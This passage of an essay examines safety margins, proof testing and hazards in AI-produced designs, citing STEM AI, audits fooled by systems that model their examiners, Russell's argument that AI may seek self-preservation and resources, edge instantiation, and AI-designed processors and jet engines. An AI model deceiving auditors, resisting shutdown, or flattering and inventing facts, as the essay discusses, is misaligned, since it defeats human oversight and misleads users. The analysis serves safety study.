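The tube example supports the central step, since neither the column formula nor tests of narrow tubes reveal the tube's breaking point. But Maier and colleagues also call the harmful regime a plausible default, which is a much stronger claim than that no one can rule it out. They reason that the error can grow in every direction the proxy leaves unconstrained. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, and the two reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors.

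Their conclusion is also hard to apply, because a designer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether a proposed limit lies before or after it. A limit set by guesswork may give up large real gains or provide no protection. Early stopping itself adds to one of the errors they list, the gap between the trained model and the optimum. The argument is more persuasive as a case for moving in small steps and checking the real result at each one, where a check is possible and a failed step can be undone. An engineer who widened the tube one centimetre at a time and load-tested each version would find the breaking point soon after passing it.

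### Tests beyond the specification

A physical test doesn't depend on the designer's list of failure modes, because the object will fail in whatever way comes first. A *proof load* is a deliberate overload that a finished structure has to survive. Vrouwenvelder calls it "the ultimate test", but recommends thinking carefully about the uncertainties that remain after it.

Testing above the working load can expose weaknesses that a test at the working load would miss. The tube with a required safety factor of 3 has a predicted strength of 150 kilonewtons, a real strength of 56 and a working load of 50. It would pass a test at its working load, but a test at 75 kilonewtons would crush it. The tube with a required factor of 2 would pass both tests. If the engineer loaded a spare one until it collapsed, it would fail at 84 kilonewtons instead of the predicted 100, and the wall would wrinkle instead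 of the whole tube bowing. The wrinkling is more useful to know about than the shortfall, because it shows that the model lacks a failure mode and that a wider tube would be weaker. An engineer who saw only that the tube fell 16 per cent short might widen it.

A proof test also removes the need to assume a shape for the lower tail of a column's strength. A column that has survived 180 kilonewtons can fail only under a greater load, provided that the test did not damage it and that it doesn't rust or crack later. The upper tail of the load remains uncertain, so the chance of a load above 180 kilonewtons could still be anywhere from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 900.

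A test covers only the kind of loading it applies. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could resist every steady force its designers had considered, so it would probably have passed a proof test with weights on its deck. Fairbairn's girder broke under repeated loading, a weakness that a single heavy load would not have revealed. Testing a prototype also does not show how much later copies vary. If thirty prototypes all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one copy in ten would fail.

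Vrouwenvelder suggests deciding whether a test is worth its price by asking beforehand which result would change a decision, and how likely that result is. If a test costs 20,000 dollars and a collapse would cost 5 million, the test pays for itself if it has more than a 0.4 per cent chance of preventing one. The chance may be lower than that for a familiar design with generous margins, but so low a figure is hard to defend for a design that a strong search has moved far from anything yet built.

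Once designers know the test, it becomes another constraint, and the optimizer will meet it with as little margin as any other constraint. The A380's wing, designed for a known test load, broke just short of it. Tests are therefore most informative when they include conditions left out of the optimization, such as a sideways push, a vibration or an unusual temperature. Anyone who built the six-joint truss designed for one load could find its fault by pushing the outer joint sideways with a finger.

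## Designs from AI systems confined to technical problems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that could design a bridge or an engine but would know nothing about people. The restriction is meant to make AI safer, but it also removes the everyday knowledge that fills the gaps in most specifications. This includes knowing that people lean on things, which is why an engineer thinks of pushing a truss sideways.

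### Training on technical problems only

One version of the idea, called *STEM AI*, dates from 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to make sure that it considered nothing else, such as its developers or itself. The main aim is to prevent deception, since a model that doesn't understand people would be much worse at tricking them.

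Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, had already made the general case for avoiding models of people. They imagine an advanced system that designs a city's mass transit network. People examine the plan, and it looks good to them. The plan probably is good if the system knows nothing about its examiners. But if the system has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good only because it suits the examiners, and their examination is then no longer what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit.

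Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten plans are good, and that the examiners approve every good plan and catch 95 per cent of the bad ones. About one in 180 approved plans is then bad. If the system has learned how to get every bad plan past the examiners, one in ten approved plans is bad, the same share as with no audit.

Keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't fully protect the audit, because engineers who reject a plan will adjust the system and try again. If only one plan in ten is good and they keep trying until the examiners approve one, the approved plan has a 31 per cent chance of being bad. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this effect but expect it to be weaker than that of a system that aims for approval throughout its search.

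They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If a sign error makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, the result is likely to be much worse when the objective describes human preferences than when it describes a puzzle.

STEM AI, which is confined to technical problems, also has weaknesses. It might design a model without that restriction. A very capable STEM AI might also develop goals that conflict with people's, so developers would still have to detect and restrict any goal-directed search inside it. Finally, STEM AI could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, although the technology it produced might make those systems easier to build.

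### Variables that nobody mentioned

A system with no goals beyond its assigned problem can still design something dangerous. Suppose it has to find the lightest steel panel that will heat a room with 1,000 watts. Each square metre of panel gives off 10 watts for every degree above the room's temperature of 20 degrees Celsius. At 60 degrees, the panel needs an area of 2.5 square metres and, if it is a millimetre thick, weighs about 20 kilograms. At 520 degrees, it needs only 0.2 square metres and weighs about 1.6 kilograms. A real panel gives off more heat per degree when it is very hot, so the saving would be even larger. If the steel can withstand 520 degrees, the optimizer will choose the hotter panel, which meets the specification but will set fire to a curtain that touches it.

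Few human engineers would consider this panel, because they know that hot surfaces burn people. The system's search includes it because designs are scored only on weight and heat, and the search covers temperatures that a person would rule out without thinking. No one specified a temperature limit because it seemed obvious.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online debate about the dangers of AI. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of the claim for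 cases where quantities omitted from the objective compete for resources with those it includes.

*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (AI Impacts, 2017) reproduces Russell's wider argument that an AI system's objective may not match human values, and that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to complete its task. Keeping a system ignorant of itself defends against self-preservation but not against a mismatched objective, which is the only problem with the heating panel.

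Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls a closely related problem *edge instantiation*. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the maximum of most objectives that people might give an advanced AI tends to lie at an edge of the solution space that people would find weirdly extreme. For example, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested training AI systems to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. Maximization systematically favours an extreme kind of smile, whereas ambiguity in the objective alone might produce any kind.

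Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. If the engineer limits the heating panel to 60 degrees, the search has to use 2.5 square metres of steel, but it can still save weight by making the sheet thinner. A panel a tenth of a millimetre thick weighs 2 kilograms, and its edges can cut a hand. Arbital uses the term *nearest unblocked strategy* for this pattern, in which blocking one extreme solution leads to another nearby.

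Giving an AI a fixed target instead of a quantity to maximize may not help either. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI agent gets full marks for putting at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. It could still flood the workplace to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

Arbital suggests three ways to keep strong optimization from producing unsafe designs: an objective that includes everything people care about, a limit on optimization (quantilizers are one attempt), or a preference for solutions that change little else. The first is especially hard for STEM AI, because the system isn't supposed to represent what people care about.

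*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an optimizer will choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is a good argument about quantities that affect the score. A system unsure how much heat its steel can take would keep the panel safely below the temperature at which the steel fails. But that uncertainty gives it no reason to keep the panel below the temperature at which a curtain burns, unless burning curtains lower the score.

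*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts Russell's claim when optimization pushes the counted variables to unusual values, but questions it when those variables need only reach plausible values. If the specification asked for any panel under 25 kilograms, both the 60-degree and 520-degree panels would qualify, and the choice would depend on how the search picked among qualifying panels. The cauldron example is an exception to this reply, because the agent goes to extremes only to make an ordinary result more certain.

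### A generator that works as advertised

A design can also be hazardous without being extreme. John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes an inventor who asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the inventor publishes the plans. People realize only later that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have told the inventor this if the inventor had asked.

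The hazard does not really come from optimization, since any simple fusion generator might have it, and a human inventor could have overlooked it after years of work. Testing the generator's performance would not have revealed the problem, and no one can withdraw a plan once it is published.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on every user asking the right questions. A table saw that stops when its blade touches skin protects everyone once its designer gets the mechanism right, while any user of an ordinary saw can make a mistake and get hurt. One reader objected that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. On this view, people can stay responsible for some of the safety work while AI tools help them get better at it.

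Wentworth's remedy is to give a powerful AI its own model of what people want, so that its solutions can take this into account. Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems without such a model, though they don't regard their arguments as decisive. They acknowledge that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how to automate writing correct ones without modelling people. A system that knows nothing about people is therefore less able to fool its examiners but also less able to warn them, although it can still predict how hot a panel will get if someone thinks to ask.

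### How far ordinary safeguards reach

Most dangerous designs of this kind would probably never reach a customer. Someone would build a prototype of the heating panel and notice the heat from across the room. Safety standards translate human needs into physical limits on temperature, voltage and sharp edges, which an engineer can add to the specification even if the system has no information about the human body. And a system trained on all of engineering might predict buckling and fatigue better than any human designer, so it could miss fewer technical failure modes than Moisseiff did at Tacoma.

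Qualification tests can also restore a safety margin that nobody has checked. *Main engine of China's reusable rocket passes long-duration firing test* (Du, 2026) describes an engine that its makers ran for 620 seconds in total, 3.5 times the rocket's expected flight time. An engine that a search had trimmed to last exactly one flight would fail such a test.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier goes further in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the essay that started the debate Russell joined. He argues that the designer hardly matters because the danger comes from the physical device that does the harm, whether a person, a program or a random process is behind it. Certification already works roughly this way, since inspectors test the panel rather than its inventor. But they choose their tests partly from experience of how earlier products failed, and that experience is a poorer guide to a design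 that resembles none of them.

Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving, which would be hard with a design like Thompson's evolved circuit. If they can't tell what a part does, they can't tell which conditions it depends on, so they don't know what to test.

### From an unsafe product to a catastrophe

The maker of a dangerous heating panel would recall it after one or two house fires. A flawed design can cause a catastrophe only if the damage grows faster than people can notice and undo it.

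A company might test a new home battery by installing 1,000 units for a year. If a design flaw makes one battery in 200 catch fire each year, the trial has a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. If the flaw causes fires only from the tenth year, the trial will miss it, and a million homes may have the battery by the time the fires start.

Another flaw might be harmless in a single battery. Suppose every battery switches off during a certain kind of voltage disturbance. In the trial, the grid would lose at most 5 megawatts, which the operators might not notice. With a million batteries, it could lose 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large power stations, when it is already under strain. A full-scale test beforehand would have to be run on the national grid itself.

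Using a variety of battery designs limits the damage. If any new design has a 1 per cent chance of this flaw and a hundred firms each supply 10,000 homes with their own design, an average of 10,000 homes will have a flawed battery, and there is practically no chance that half of all the homes will. If one design supplies every home, the average is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all million batteries are flawed. Strong optimization probably makes it more likely that one design will supply every home, because buyers have good reason to choose the design with the best score.

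Some harm also continues after people stop using a product. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases destroy the ozone layer. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they remain for decades. No AI was involved, and nobody intended harm. Governments contained the damage by agreeing in 1987 to restrict production, but they could do so only because scientists had understood the problem in time.

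A search for better materials or organisms could go wrong in a similar way, and a product that reproduces itself would be even harder to withdraw. The argument is strongest for products that are numerous and identical, or whose effects are delayed or hard to reverse. It is much weaker for bridges, engines and heaters, which mostly fail one at a time.

### Two processors and a jet engine

No published account appears to trace a serious accident to an AI-made design that was hazardous for these reasons. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such designs have been in use for long, and some of the most ambitious recent ones are still in the laboratory.

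In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a processor for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and an AI system designed and verified the processor in under two weeks. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company checked the design. The tests exercised more than 95 per cent of the code and functions in every part of the design. The company also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has stated properties, and ran the design on a reconfigurable chip, where it ran AI models in real time. The checks found no defects in the first version of the circuit.

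The company predicted from measurements on that chip that a version made specially for the design would process 1.75 times as much as a comparable Nvidia product while using a little over half the power. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The AI system wrote both the circuit and the test environment, so if it misread the specification, the same mistake could appear in both. Running real models on real hardware is a more independent check, but it covers only the models and conditions that people try.

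In November 2026 the company presented a second processor, Frostbite, for which its AI agents also invented the basic architecture. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. The agents first wrote a 141-page specification, but the team deleted it after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Groups of agents then proposed changes and tested each one on a surrogate, a fast software model of the whole chip.

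| Programs | Efficiency compared with a simple conventional processor core |
|---|---|
| Ten used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| Fifteen kept for the final test | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The advantage on the unseen programs is progress, but it is 36 per cent smaller than on the programs used for tuning. Part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups of programs. Holding back 15 programs tests whether the design suits new software, but not whether the model of the chip is accurate. The company has not yet manufactured Frostbite, and all the power figures come from models.

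The search also produced a useful feature that nobody had requested. Idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbouring parts, or switch off if there is none. Optimization can therefore improve details that a specification leaves out, as well as neglect them, at least when improving them raises the score.

Unlike the two processors so far, a jet engine can physically endanger people. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a spring 2026 contest in which seven teams, made up of 31 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed and built small jet engines with AI assistants. The assistants were general language models, so the contest did not test a system kept from learning about people. Students found that the assistants were good at suggesting alternatives and filling gaps in knowledge, but that they also tended to invent facts and flatter, and had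 a poor grasp of physics.

Two teams reached a full engine test. One had relied heavily on AI to compare designs. Its combustor, which burns the fuel, had lit at the first attempt, but in the engine test the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. The other team had resisted using AI and had more experience with such engines. Its engine ran on jet fuel, produced thrust and won the contest.

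Two engines are too few to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. Designers have a reason to make the gap between rotor and housing as narrow as they can, because this reduces leakage, but MIT AeroAstro gives no cause for the rubbing. A manufacturing fault could also explain it, since the students were on a very tight schedule. The failure stopped one engine during a supervised test.
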